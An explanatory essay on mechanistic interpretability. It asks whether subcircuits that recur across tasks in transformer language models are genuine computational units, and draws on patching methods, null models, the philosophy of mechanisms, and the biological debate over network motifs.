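# Does recurrence across tasks show that a network subcircuit is a genuine computational unit?

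## Circuits, subcircuits and three kinds of recurrence

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers examine the model's weights and internal activity to try to work out which parts do what, usually one behaviour at a time. They pick a narrow task, such as completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and look for a *circuit*, a small set of the network's parts that causes the model to get the answer right. Researchers have found the same parts in circuits for different tasks, and similar arrangements of parts in different models. They often conclude that what recurs is a real unit of the computation, something like a subroutine in a program. The question is whether recurrence is good evidence for that conclusion.

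The answer affects how well researchers can understand and edit a model. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) describe a pessimistic case in which a model handles each task in a way specific to that task. A catalogue of circuits for every task would then be as complicated as the full model, leaving researchers no better off. If tasks instead shared a modest number of reusable parts, the catalogue would be shorter and a finding about one task could carry over to another. Li and Subramani (2026) point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that editing weights shared by many tasks may alter behaviours the editor did not intend to change.

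### Components and the residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one version of Llama 3.1 needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

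Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the picture of this process that circuit research still uses. Each token position has a running vector, the *residual stream*. A layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in, so that the stream at any depth is just a sum:

stream = original token vector + outputs of all attention heads so far + outputs of all MLP blocks so far

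*Attention heads* move information between positions. A head at the last word of a prompt can take information from the stream at an earlier word and add it to the stream at its own position. The heads in a layer work independently of each other. An *MLP block* (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time, passing the vector through a large bank of simple units called neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) associates these blocks with transforming information and retrieving facts. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely continuation.

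A *component* is any part that a researcher can intervene on separately: a head, an MLP block or a single MLP neuron. Because outputs add up and persist in the stream, any component can influence any component in a later layer. We can therefore draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and possible influences as edges. A *circuit* is a sparse subgraph responsible for one behaviour. A *subcircuit* is a part of a circuit with its own proposed operation, such as "find the repeated name".

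### From one prompt to a circuit

*Ablation* is the bluntest way to find out what a component does. For example, a researcher can run the model on "The Colosseum is in" with one head's output set to zero and see whether the logit for "Rome" falls. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the head's usual output as a constant offset. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results from zeros in *Interpretability in the Wild*, so they substituted the component's average output over a set of reference prompts. This removes whatever varies from prompt to prompt and keeps what stays the same.

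Ablation also disturbs too much at once. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the Colosseum prompt to make the point. The model's activations carry many facts about it: that the text is English, that it concerns a location, that the landmark is the Colosseum. Disabling a component that handles any of these may cost the model its answer. *Activation patching* isolates one of them by bringing in a second prompt that differs in a single respect. The procedure takes three runs:

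1. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and store every component's activation. The model favours "Rome".
2. Run it on "The Louvre is in" and store the activations again. The model favours "Paris".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt once more, overwrite one component's activation with its stored value from the Louvre run, and let everything downstream recompute.

A common measure is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". If this margin collapses in the last run, the component was carrying information about which landmark the prompt names. A component that only detects English text has much the same activation in both runs, so patching it changes little. Finding that component would require patching from an Italian prompt, such as "Il Colosseo è dentro". A patching result always depends on the contrast between two prompts, so a circuit found with one contrast can lack parts that another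 would have revealed.

The direction of the patch matters too. Copying Louvre activations into the Colosseum run, which researchers call *noising*, tests whether the original activation was necessary. *Denoising* copies a Colosseum activation into the Louvre run and tests whether that is sufficient to restore "Rome". The two tests can give different results. Suppose that two heads both carry the landmark's identity to the last position and that either is enough. Noising one head has no effect, because the other still carries the identity, while denoising either restores the answer. If instead a later neuron responds only when it receives both heads' outputs, noising either head breaks the answer, but denoising one alone doesn't restore it. A researcher who patches one component at a time in one direction can therefore miss part of the circuit.

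Patching is also expensive, because each component at each position needs a run of its own. GPT-2 XL, an older and fairly small model by present standards, has 1,200 attention heads, so a prompt of 100 tokens calls for 120,000 runs. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a shortcut that uses gradients. A gradient is the slope of the margin with respect to an activation: how much the margin would change if the activation moved slightly. The attribution score is an estimate of what patching would do:

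score = (activation in Louvre run − activation in Colosseum run) × slope of the margin

In an invented example, a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the Colosseum prompt and 0.5 on the Louvre prompt, and the slope is 0.8. The score is (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.8 = −1.2, so patching that neuron should cut the margin by about 1.2. A head's output is a vector, so its score is the sum of these products over all entries. One backward pass gives the slopes for all components, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to rank them all. Nanda estimates that this reduces the computation for GPT-2 XL about 30,000-fold.

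Attribution is less accurate than true patching, because a slope describes the margin only near its starting point, and a patch may be a large step away from it. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) reports a weak correlation between attribution scores and true patching effects (R² = 0.27, meaning that the scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation), and the scores tended to overstate the effects roughly twofold. Attribution can also understate an effect. Where the margin has levelled off, the slope is close to zero, so an important component gets a low score. A refinement called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) reduces this error by averaging the slope over several points between the two prompts, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains. Nanda recommends using attribution to draw up a shortlist, then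 checking it with more rigorous methods.

Researchers can turn scores into a circuit by keeping the top-scoring fraction of components, 10% in Li and Subramani's main experiments. They can also start with the whole graph and delete, one by one, the edges whose patching has the least effect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes both approaches, along with methods that learn which edges to keep by optimisation.

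### Testing a circuit and comparing two

A candidate circuit then has to pass tests of necessity and sufficiency as a whole. It is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it still reproduces the behaviour when researchers ablate the components outside it. Wang and colleagues ran such tests on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They found a circuit of 26 heads for completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. When they replaced the activity of heads outside the circuit with averages and left the MLP blocks intact, the model kept 87% of its margin between the right name and the wrong one.

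Necessity was harder to establish. Knocking out all the heads that normally copy the name to the output reduced the margin by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A part can therefore account for most of an intact model's performance on a task and still look unnecessary when someone removes it.

For comparing the circuits of two tasks, the usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

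J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the circuit for landmarks contains ten heads, the circuit for capital cities contains eight, and six heads belong to both. The union has 10 + 8 − 6 = 12 heads, so the Jaccard index is J = 6/12 = 0.5. The same six heads make up 75% of the smaller circuit, so "percentage overlap" depends on the denominator. The 78% that Merullo and colleagues report for two tasks is a Jaccard index, with 25 shared heads out of 32. The index expected by chance depends on how much of the model each circuit takes up.

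The measured overlap between circuits also depends on the extraction method. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for the same tasks from the same models with two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and a variant called relevance patching, and the two methods' circuits for a given task had a Jaccard index of 0.23. Circuits of equal size with that index share about 37% of their components. An overlap between two tasks is therefore hard to interpret unless the same method produced both circuits, and even then the method's biases may account for some of the overlap.

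A claim that two tasks use the same circuitry is also incomplete unless it specifies the *granularity*, the size of the parts chosen for the analysis. Qwen3-4B, one of the five models in Li and Subramani's main comparison, has 36 layers, each with 32 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 1,188 components at the coarse level. At the finer level of MLP neurons, the five models have between 229,376 and 350,208 parts each. Two tasks that rely on different neurons inside the same MLP block share a component at the coarse level but may share nothing at the fine one. Some researchers instead use *features*, directions in the activity that a separate learning procedure extracts, which give yet another count.

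### What "recurrence" can mean

In the literature, recurrence covers three claims that call for different evidence.

One kind of recurrence is a small wiring pattern that occurs many times within a single network. Systems biologists call such a pattern a *network motif* if it occurs more often than expected under a *null model*, which assumes the pattern has no special role. The copies have the same layout but consist of different parts. This idea is awkward to apply to transformers. If components A, B and C are in successive layers, the residual stream lets A feed B and C, and B feed C. The same holds for every such trio, so the architecture alone fixes the count in the full graph. A count is informative only within a circuit that someone has already pruned, where it also depends on the pruning method.

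*Reuse* means that the same physical part, such as head 6 of layer 9, belongs to the circuits for two tasks in the same model. Its weights are the same for both tasks, but its function may differ. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) separates two things that can change with the task: which facts a head responds to and how its output affects later components. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), an average of 73% of the heads associated with representing a task were common to two styles of prompt for that task, and they produced the same outputs under both. Heads that served different tasks often produced a different output for each. Wang and colleagues also found heads with a different function from their usual one. Their circuit includes *induction heads*, which are known for continuing repeated sequences (having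 seen A followed by B, they promote B after the next A), but in this circuit the heads' output served mainly to signal the position of the repeated name.

The remaining claim is *universality*, the hypothesis that similar networks trained on similar data will form similar circuits (*On the geometry and topology of representations*, 2025). Separately trained models have no parts in common, and head 6 of layer 9 in one need not correspond to the head with the same number in another, so we have to compare the parts by what they do. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which models converge on the same algorithms, from a strong version, in which their internal representations converge too. They judge the weak version better supported.

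However, part of the support they cite is recurrence "across models, tasks, and scales". Recurrence across tasks within one model is reuse, and it doesn't show whether a second model would learn the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues likewise group findings across model scales, languages and tasks as "recurring motifs". They use "motif" without the comparison with a null model that biologists make, and they add that such work often relies mainly on structural overlap. Merullo and colleagues claim recurrence across both models and tasks in one paper. They report that the indirect-object circuit from GPT-2 small reappears in the larger GPT-2 medium, and that most of its heads in GPT-2 medium also serve a second task.

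Either finding could have held without the other. A model might use the same set of heads for fifty tasks even if no other model had a counterpart to that set. Two models might also share every mechanism but use a separate circuit for each task. Researchers would then have to write the catalogue only once, but it would still need an entry for every task.

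## What would make a recurring subcircuit a genuine unit

Papers that report shared heads rarely spell out how they get from the overlap to a claim about units. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Certain components appear in the circuits for two or more tasks.
2. If those components formed a unit whose operation all the tasks need, we would expect them to appear in each circuit.
3. We would not expect this otherwise.
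4. So the components probably form a unit.

The first premise is a measurement, and the second is plausible, since training can build on a mechanism that already exists. The third usually goes unstated, and most of the trouble lies there. Bayes' rule shows how much depends on it. Write R for the recurrence and U for the hypothesis that the components form a unit:

odds of U after seeing R = odds of U before × P(R | U) / P(R | not U)

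The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose a researcher starts at even odds, and a genuine unit would recur with probability 0.9. If the components would recur with probability 0.1 even if they were not a unit, the ratio is 9, and seeing them recur should raise the researcher's confidence to 90%. If that probability is 0.6, the ratio is 1.5, and the same observation should raise confidence to only 60%.

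P(R | not U) is an average over all the rival explanations, weighted by their plausibility, so one plausible rival that makes recurrence likely can greatly weaken the evidence. Suppose a rival guarantees recurrence and has a 50% chance of being true if the components are not a unit. Then P(R | not U) is at least 0.5, and the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 2.

### Rival explanations

The simplest rival is chance. Two large circuits in a small model are bound to share something.

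Some components may also do work that nearly every task needs. When a word like "Colosseum" is split into several tokens, some early component presumably has to combine them before a later one can look up the landmark's city. Such components would appear in circuits for landmarks, spelling and translation. They may well be real parts of the computation, but their recurrence is no evidence that they perform a more specific operation, such as looking up locations.

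Tasks can share a format as well. "The Colosseum is in" and "The headquarters of Fiat is in" both end in "is in" and are completed by a city. A head that promotes place names after "in" would belong to both circuits even if the model looked up landmarks and companies with separate components.

The extraction method may select the same components whatever the task. If an attribution method overstates the effects of components with large outputs, those components will rank in the top 10% on every task.

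When a mechanism recurs in separately trained models, their shared training data or architecture may explain the recurrence. Two transformers trained on much the same web text do not provide independent evidence. The mechanism could still be a unit in each of them, but finding it in the second adds little to the evidence from the first.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

Suppose that a model has N components and that we draw two circuits from it at random, one with a components and one with b, every component being equally likely. Each component of the first circuit has a b/N chance of being in the second as well. There are a of them, so on average the circuits share

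expected overlap = a × b / N

A Jaccard index of 0.3 would be far above chance for two small circuits but below chance for two large ones. Qwen3-4B has 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks. Two randomly chosen circuits that each contain 10% of these components, or 119, would share about 119 × 119 / 1,188 ≈ 12, which gives an index of about 0.05. If each circuit contained half the components, they would share about 297, which gives an index of 0.33.

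In *Neural Reuse in the Evolution and Development of the Brain*, Anderson and Penner-Wilger (2013) compared the networks of brain regions active in ten domains, such as emotion and attention. The mean overlap between two networks, measured as the number of shared regions divided by the networks' average size, was 0.60, compared with 0.50 for random networks of the same size. For the connections between regions, the overlap was 0.09, compared with 0.14 in random networks. The regions therefore recurred across domains somewhat more than chance would predict, but the connections between them recurred less than chance would predict.

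A uniform draw is the weakest null model because it treats all components as equally likely to enter a circuit. Suppose 80 of Qwen3-4B's components do general work and enter every circuit, while each circuit's other 39 components are chosen at random. Two such circuits share about 81 components, a Jaccard index of 0.52, although their tasks have nothing in common beyond the general work. The uniform model predicts about 12 shared components, give or take 3, so a researcher who relied on it would report an overwhelmingly significant overlap.

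In general, if component *i* enters each circuit independently with probability pᵢ, the expected overlap is the sum of pᵢ² over all components. For circuits of a given size, that sum is smallest when all the probabilities are equal, as in a uniform draw. Any unevenness common to both tasks therefore raises the overlap expected without a shared unit.

A better null model preserves the differences in how often components appear in circuits. Researchers can extract circuits for many unrelated tasks, count how often each component appears, and draw random circuits that include each component at its observed rate. Because the same method extracts all the observed circuits, this null model also accounts for much of that method's bias. Biologists who study network motifs similarly compare a real network with random ones in which every node keeps its number of connections.

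### What makes a part real

A shared unit is only one possible explanation for overlap greater than a good null model predicts. Philosophers and scientists have proposed several tests of whether something is a real part of a system, and the role of recurrence differs greatly between them.

Simon (1962), in *The architecture of complexity*, called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions within its subsystems are much stronger than those between them. One of his examples is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Cubicles in the same room soon reach the same temperature, while the rooms can differ for much longer. Each room is a natural part of the building, even if no two rooms are alike.

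For a subcircuit, the equivalent test is whether its components affect one another much more than they affect the rest of the model. Recurrence can't settle this, since two heads might appear together in fifty circuits because fifty tasks need both, even if neither affects the other. Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's paper, found near-decomposability a little optimistic because the connections that cut across subsystems are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict. The residual stream gives some grounds for the same worry about transformers.

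Another approach, from Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), treats a thing as real if several independent methods detect it, a property he calls *robustness*. For example, we see and feel the edges of a table in the same place, and few illusions could fool both senses so consistently. If each of m independent methods fails with probability p, they all fail together with probability pᵐ, so three methods that each fail 20% of the time will all fail together only 0.8% of the time.

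Finding a subcircuit in ten tasks may not amount to ten independent detections, because the detection method often stays the same and its errors can recur too. Wimsatt describes a similar problem in evolutionary biology. Almost all of twelve mathematical models implied that group selection, in which natural selection acts on whole groups of organisms, should rarely matter. Michael Wade then found strong group selection in laboratory populations of flour beetles. He reexamined the models and found five unrealistic assumptions that recurred among them, each of which counted against group selection. Every model made at least three of these assumptions. Their agreement had looked robust because the models differed in other ways.

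By Wimsatt's standard, a subcircuit that serves only one task can be real if ablation, patching and direct analysis of the weights all identify it. Recurrence across tasks is further evidence only if the tasks and methods differ in relevant ways. Schupbach, a philosopher of science, argues that the usual formal definitions of such diversity are unsatisfactory and proposes one based on explanation. Applied here, his approach suggests that a new task is worth adding if it could rule out a rival explanation that the earlier tasks did not.

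The criterion closest to what circuit researchers do comes from the philosophy of neuroscience. Carl Craver proposed in 2007 that a component belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the component changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the component. He called this *mutual manipulability*. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, regard the criticism of it as decisive. The main difficulty is that a behaviour consists of the activities of its parts, so nobody can change the behaviour separately and then observe the parts respond, as they could with a cause and its effect.

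Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, reply by restating the test in terms of inputs and outputs. Their example is a roundworm that backs up when someone taps its head. Three experiments together are enough to show that a neuron is part of the mechanism:

- tap the head, and the neuron fires as the worm reverses;
- silence the neuron and tap the head, and the worm reverses differently or not at all;
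- stimulate the neuron directly, and the worm reverses.

The neuron's activity also has to match across the experiments. Making it fire at a rate that no tap could produce reveals little about how the worm responds to taps. Activation patching meets this condition better than zero ablation, because it patches in a value that the component produces on a real prompt.

All three experiments concern a single behaviour, so a component that serves only one task can pass the test. Craver and colleagues also define a mechanism by what it does, so there is a mechanism for the worm's reversal but no mechanism of the worm as such. A head that passes for two tasks therefore belongs to two mechanisms, but it may not do the same job in both.

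Passing the test is sufficient but not necessary, and both of their exceptions have counterparts in transformers. Removing one kidney has little effect because the other compensates, much as other heads in GPT-2 small took over the name-copying. The other exception is a bicycle's bottom bracket, the fixed housing in which the pedal spindle turns. A bicycle is useless without one, but nobody can propel it by altering the bracket. A component with a constant output could likewise support dozens of tasks, and ablating it to zero would place it in every circuit even though it does nothing to distinguish one input from another.

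Michael Anderson, by contrast, treats recurrence as normal. In *Neural reuse* (2010), he argues that the brain uses the same local circuits for many purposes. He distinguishes a circuit's *working*, the operation it performs, from its *uses*, the tasks it contributes to. In 1,469 brain-imaging experiments, a typical region of the cortex was active in nine of eleven domains, which ranged from vision to reasoning.

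Anderson also argues that the domains are too varied for similarity between them to explain the result. Each experiment subtracts the activity seen in a control task, which should remove most of what tasks have in common, such as viewing a stimulus or making a response. He also reports the same pattern when he divides the cortex into nearly 1,000 small regions, but later figures make this check less reassuring. Anderson and Penner-Wilger report activity in nine domains on average for 78 large regions, but in only five for 595 small ones. Sparser data may explain part of the drop, since each small region was active in about ten tasks, compared with 95 for a large one. Even so, the choice of granularity matters here too.

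Knowing that a subcircuit is used in many tasks also doesn't establish how it works. Anderson and Penner-Wilger tried to infer this for one small brain area involved in representing both fingers and numbers. They searched 2,603 imaging studies and found 80 tasks that activate the area, including ones that involve holding back a response or judging alphabetical order. They proposed that it works as an array of pointers, an ordered list whose entries refer to items stored elsewhere. As support, they note that people find neighbouring fingers harder to tell apart than distant ones, and that the same is true of numbers. But they derived this very general operation from the tasks it was meant to explain, and it would fit many other lists of tasks too. *Reuse in the brain and elsewhere* (2010), a published commentary, questions whether a single principle explains such cases and suggests that several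 separate causes happen to produce similar results.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, offer a precise condition for saying that a network performs a proposed operation. Their main example is a task with two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if both pairs match or both pairs differ, and no otherwise. A natural algorithm compares the first pair, compares the second pair, then compares the two results. A network *implements* this algorithm if there is a translation from its internal states to the algorithm's variables such that

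translation of (network after an intervention) = algorithm after the corresponding intervention

Suppose the first pair differs and the second matches, so the answer is no. If we overwrite the algorithm's result for the second pair with "different", the answer becomes yes. Patching the corresponding activity in the network has to flip the network's answer too, and the network has to match the algorithm on every other such swap. In one trained network, researchers found directions in a layer's activity that corresponded to the intermediate results, but no set of neurons that did. Counting shared heads or neurons could miss such a unit.

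The algorithm makes the same kind of comparison three times, but the network doesn't have to use the same components each time, or use any of them for another task. Whether a step is a genuine unit doesn't depend on how many tasks it serves.

However, the condition is too easy to satisfy if we allow any translation at all. Geiger and colleagues discuss a proof by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that, under mild assumptions and with any translation allowed, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. Geiger and colleagues accept these contrived cases as implementations but not as good explanations, because a good explanation should predict behaviour on new inputs. For example, a child who uses this algorithm to solve the task with shapes and faces should also manage shapes and arrows. If she fails, whatever represented "same" in her mind did so only within a limited domain.

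Recurrence is a successful prediction if researchers fix the translation on one task and the same internal variable then works on another. If they instead fit a new, flexible translation for each task, they could find "the same" unit almost anywhere.

### Present where needed, absent where not

Circuit researchers often test for *specificity* by checking whether ablating a task's own circuit hurts that task more than ablating another task's circuit does. This test is hard to interpret when two circuits share a reusable unit, because ablating either circuit damages both tasks. The more the tasks rely on the unit, the less specific their circuits appear. Such a unit should instead be specific to an operation, so that ablating it hurts only the tasks that need that operation.

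Take a subcircuit that supposedly finds a repeated name. The table shows how ablating this subcircuit should affect the model's answer under each of three hypotheses.

| Prompt | Finds repeated names | General-purpose part | Tied to the sentence format |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | harm | harm | harm |
| "Guests: Mary, John, Peter, John. The name listed twice is" | harm | harm | no effect |
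| "When Mary went to the store, the clerk gave a drink to" | no effect | harm | harm |
| "The Colosseum is in" | no effect | harm | no effect |

A study that used only the indirect-object sentence and the guest list would find recurrence, and it could rule out a part tied to the format. Adding more tasks with repeated names could not rule out a general-purpose part, but testing the sentence about the clerk can. If "no effect" has probability 0.9 for a repeated-name unit and 0.1 for a general-purpose part, finding no effect favours the repeated-name unit by a factor of nine. Psychologists use a similar safeguard, *discriminant validity*, which Wimsatt describes as a check that tests don't agree merely because they are insensitive to what they should measure.

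Showing that a task doesn't use a subcircuit is harder than showing that it does, because a backup may take over when the subcircuit is ablated. A head may also keep detecting repeated names in prompts where the answer doesn't depend on them, so researchers have to measure its effect on the answer as well as its activity. If the subcircuit turns out not to matter for the guest-list task, the model may have a second mechanism for the same operation, in which case the unit is real but narrower than they supposed. If the subcircuit matters in two tasks, transplanting its activity from one to the other can test whether it carries the same information in both.

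Before looking at the results, researchers also need to decide which tasks require the operation. Otherwise they can redescribe any task in which the subcircuit matters as one that required the operation, which is easy to do when the operation is as vague as "keeping track of entities".

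## The feed-forward loop: counting patterns against random networks

Systems biologists have argued since 2002 over which null model to use when a small pattern recurs in a network. Their usual example is the *feed-forward loop*, in which node X regulates node Y, and both regulate node Z.

The bacterium *E. coli* has a feed-forward loop for digesting the sugar arabinose. The protein Crp regulates the gene for another protein, AraC, and both regulate the genes for breaking down arabinose. Proteins that regulate genes like this are called *transcription factors*. To draw the whole network, biologists represent each operon, a group of neighbouring genes that the cell transcribes together, as a node. They add an edge from one operon to another if the first encodes a transcription factor that regulates the second.

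Uri Alon's group at the Weizmann Institute assembled such a network for *E. coli* from a database and the literature. It had 424 operons and 577 interactions, including 58 in which an operon regulated itself. The other 519 interactions contained 40 feed-forward loops. To judge whether 40 was a lot, the group had to estimate how many loops such a network would contain if nothing favoured them.

### Shuffling the edges

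Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002), in *Network Motifs*, compared each real network with shuffled copies of itself:

1. Count every pattern of three or four connected nodes in the real network. There are 13 possible three-node patterns and 199 four-node ones.
2. Pick two edges at random, say X → Z and V → W, and exchange their targets to get X → W and V → Z. Skip the swap if either new edge already exists. Repeat until the network is thoroughly mixed.
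3. Count the patterns again, and do the same for 1,000 shuffled networks.
4. For each pattern, compute Z = (real count − mean shuffled count) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts.

The swaps change which node regulates which, but every node keeps the same number of incoming edges (its *in-degree*) and outgoing edges (its *out-degree*). This matters because a few transcription factors regulate many operons, and these hubs would produce some feed-forward loops even if their targets were random.

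The shuffled *E. coli* networks had 7 feed-forward loops on average, with a standard deviation of 3, so

Z = (40 − 7) / 3 = 11

The published Z-score is 10. It differs from the value calculated from the printed mean and standard deviation because those are rounded. If the counts in the shuffled networks followed a normal distribution, a Z-score of 10 or more would occur in about one in 10²³ of them.

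Milo and colleagues required more than a high Z-score to call a pattern a *motif*. Fewer than 1% of the shuffled networks could contain as many copies as the real one, the real network had to have at least four copies with no nodes in common, and the real count had to exceed the shuffled mean by more than 10%. For four-node patterns, they also adjusted the shuffled networks until every three-node pattern was as common as in the real one. Otherwise, a four-node pattern could have looked significant only because it contained a feed-forward loop.

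The transcription networks of *E. coli* and yeast shared two motifs: the feed-forward loop and the *bi-fan*, in which X and Y both regulate Z and W. The neural network of the roundworm *C. elegans* also had both, along with the *bi-parallel*, in which X connects to Y and Z, which both connect to W.

| Network | Pattern | Real count | Shuffled count (mean ± SD) | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | feed-forward loop | 40 | 7 ± 3 | 10 |
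| *E. coli* | bi-fan | 203 | 47 ± 12 | 13 |
| Yeast | feed-forward loop | 70 | 11 ± 4 | 14 |
| Yeast | bi-fan | 1,812 | 300 ± 40 | 41 |
| *C. elegans* | feed-forward loop | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 |
| *C. elegans* | bi-fan | 127 | 55 ± 13 | 5.3 |
| *C. elegans* | bi-parallel | 227 | 35 ± 10 | 20 |

Many of the copies share transcription factors, so there are fewer independent examples than the total count. The 40 loops in *E. coli* have only 10 different transcription factors in the X position. Sharing increases the number of bi-fans even faster, because two transcription factors that share 20 targets can form 190 bi-fans, one for each pair of targets.

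Milo and colleagues suggested that gene and neuron networks share motifs because both process information, and that their approach might uncover the basic building blocks of most networks.

### Motifs in a network built without them

Shuffling a network removes its spatial structure as well as its motifs. Neurons in *C. elegans* tend to connect to their neighbours, but shuffling swaps edges regardless of distance, so the shuffled networks contain many long connections that the real worm lacks. Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues (2004), in *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, argued that local clustering alone might produce the worm's motifs.

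To show that this was possible, they placed 900 nodes on a 30 × 30 grid and added edges at random, with a probability that fell with distance along a Gaussian curve. No rule favoured any pattern. They ran the standard test with 2,000 shuffled networks, and all three of the patterns listed for *C. elegans* in the table were significant, with Z-scores above 2. The grid also reproduced the worm's profile of three-node patterns fairly well, although they hadn't designed it as a realistic model of the worm.

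The reason is simple geometry. If X connects to Y and Y connects to Z, both connections are probably short, so Z is probably near X, and an edge from X to Z is more likely than it would be between two random nodes. Itzkovitz and Alon, in *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks*, derived the size of the effect. For N nodes on a flat grid, with k outgoing edges per node and a Gaussian of width R, the expected numbers of feed-forward loops are

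local connections: N × k³ / (6πR²)

random connections: k³

The ratio of the two is N / (6πR²). If R were 3 grid steps, a 900-node grid would have about 900 / 170 ≈ 5 times as many loops as a random network with the same number of edges. The ratio also grows with N, so any large enough network of local connections will pass the test.

Artzy-Randrup and colleagues also tested networks that grow one node at a time, with each new node connecting preferentially to nodes that already have many connections. When every edge pointed from the older node to the newer one, the feed-forward loop was significantly more common than in the shuffled networks. When the edges had random directions, it was significantly less common. Neither growth rule involved selection for or against the loop, but a researcher using the standard test would have concluded that evolution favoured it in the first case and disfavoured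 it in the second.

Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004) replied in the same issue of *Science* with *Response to Comment on "Network Motifs"*. According to a summary by a physics forum user called Pythagorean, they argued that the positions of the neurons are themselves a product of selection, so a null model shouldn't take them for granted. That is a reasonable point about the worm, but it weakens the case for motifs as building blocks. If selection arranged the neurons and the arrangement produced the loops, the loops could be a side effect.

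Itzkovitz and Alon tested the geometric explanation more directly. In their basic model, where connections depend only on distance, there is one feedback loop (X → Y → Z → X) for every three feed-forward loops, whatever the size of the network or the range of the connections. The full *C. elegans* network has one for every 22. A model in which almost all connections point the same way comes closer to that ratio, and the worm's network does have a main direction, from sensory neurons, mostly in the head, to motor neurons. But such a model can't explain why so many pairs of neurons connect in both directions.

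Uneven degrees can also change the balance of feedback and feed-forward loops, so a better check compares pairs of four-node patterns whose nodes have the same in- and out-degrees. For one such pair, the distance-only model predicts a ratio of 2 to 1 and the fully directional model predicts 0.8 to 1. The ratio in the full worm network is 0.84 to 1, close to the directional prediction, but in the network of strong connections, those with at least five synapses, it is 0.08 to 1, which fits neither model. Milo and colleagues used the strong connections in 2002, so these simple geometric models don't account for the network in the original dispute, though a better spatial model might.

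The spatial objection is weaker for *E. coli*. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues themselves say that a null model based on spatial clustering would not suit transcription networks. Their growth models are the more relevant challenge for those networks.

### Drawing the random networks fairly

Even with an agreed null model, researchers have to sample from it correctly. One alternative to swapping edges is *stub-pairing*, which cuts every edge in half and joins the outgoing halves to the incoming halves at random. In 2004, King pointed out that this method samples some networks more often than others.

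For example, suppose A and B each have two outgoing edges, while C and D each have two incoming ones. There are 24 ways to pair the outgoing stubs with the incoming ones, but they produce only three distinct networks. Sixteen of the pairings produce the network in which A and B each connect once to C and once to D. Each of the other two networks, in which A sends both edges to one node and B sends both to the other, comes from only four pairings. Uniform sampling would return each network a third of the time, but stub-pairing returns the first network two-thirds of the time.

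Itzkovitz, Milo and colleagues (2004), in *Reply to "Comment on 'Subgraphs in random networks'"*, accepted the point about networks with repeated edges. They said they had used the swapping method, which is more uniform, for networks without repeated edges.

One problem with the swapping method is that each swap changes only two edges, so networks drawn close together in a run are very similar. Fodor, Brand and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic limitations in mainstream methods of identifying network motifs in biology*, ran the method four times on a larger *E. coli* network of 1,620 nodes, drawing 10,000 shuffled networks each time. The estimated p-value for the same pattern ranged from 0.011 to 10⁻²⁹. A researcher using a threshold of 0.01 would have rejected the pattern after one run and accepted it with very high confidence after another.

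This probably doesn't explain the original result for *E. coli*. Milo and colleagues got the same statistics from two different algorithms, and the count of 40 is far above the 7 expected in random networks. The problem is more serious for patterns with less extreme counts and for studies that report tiny p-values from a single run.

### What a Z-score leaves out

A sample of 1,000 shuffled networks is too small to directly estimate a probability of 1 in 10²³. A researcher who converts a Z-score into such a p-value assumes that the counts follow a normal distribution far into its tail. Fodor and colleagues constructed networks for which the counts are not normally distributed. For some of these networks, the distribution has several peaks, so a more extreme count can be more likely than a less extreme one.

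Fodor and colleagues also found a published Z-score of 2,011.9, from a network of fruit fly proteins. Under a normal distribution, that would imply a p-value of about 10⁻⁸⁷⁸⁹⁵⁹, but they calculated that the true p-value could not be below 10⁻²⁰⁵³⁸. The limit exists because the real network is one of a finite number of networks with the same degrees, so a draw in which each is equally likely has some chance of returning it.

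Such precision matters more when researchers test many patterns, and there are more than 1.5 million possible patterns of six nodes. If someone tests them all, one or two will reach a p-value of 10⁻⁶ by chance. Separating these from real motifs requires distinguishing a p-value of 10⁻⁶ from one of 10⁻¹⁰, which would take about 10 billion shuffled networks by direct sampling.

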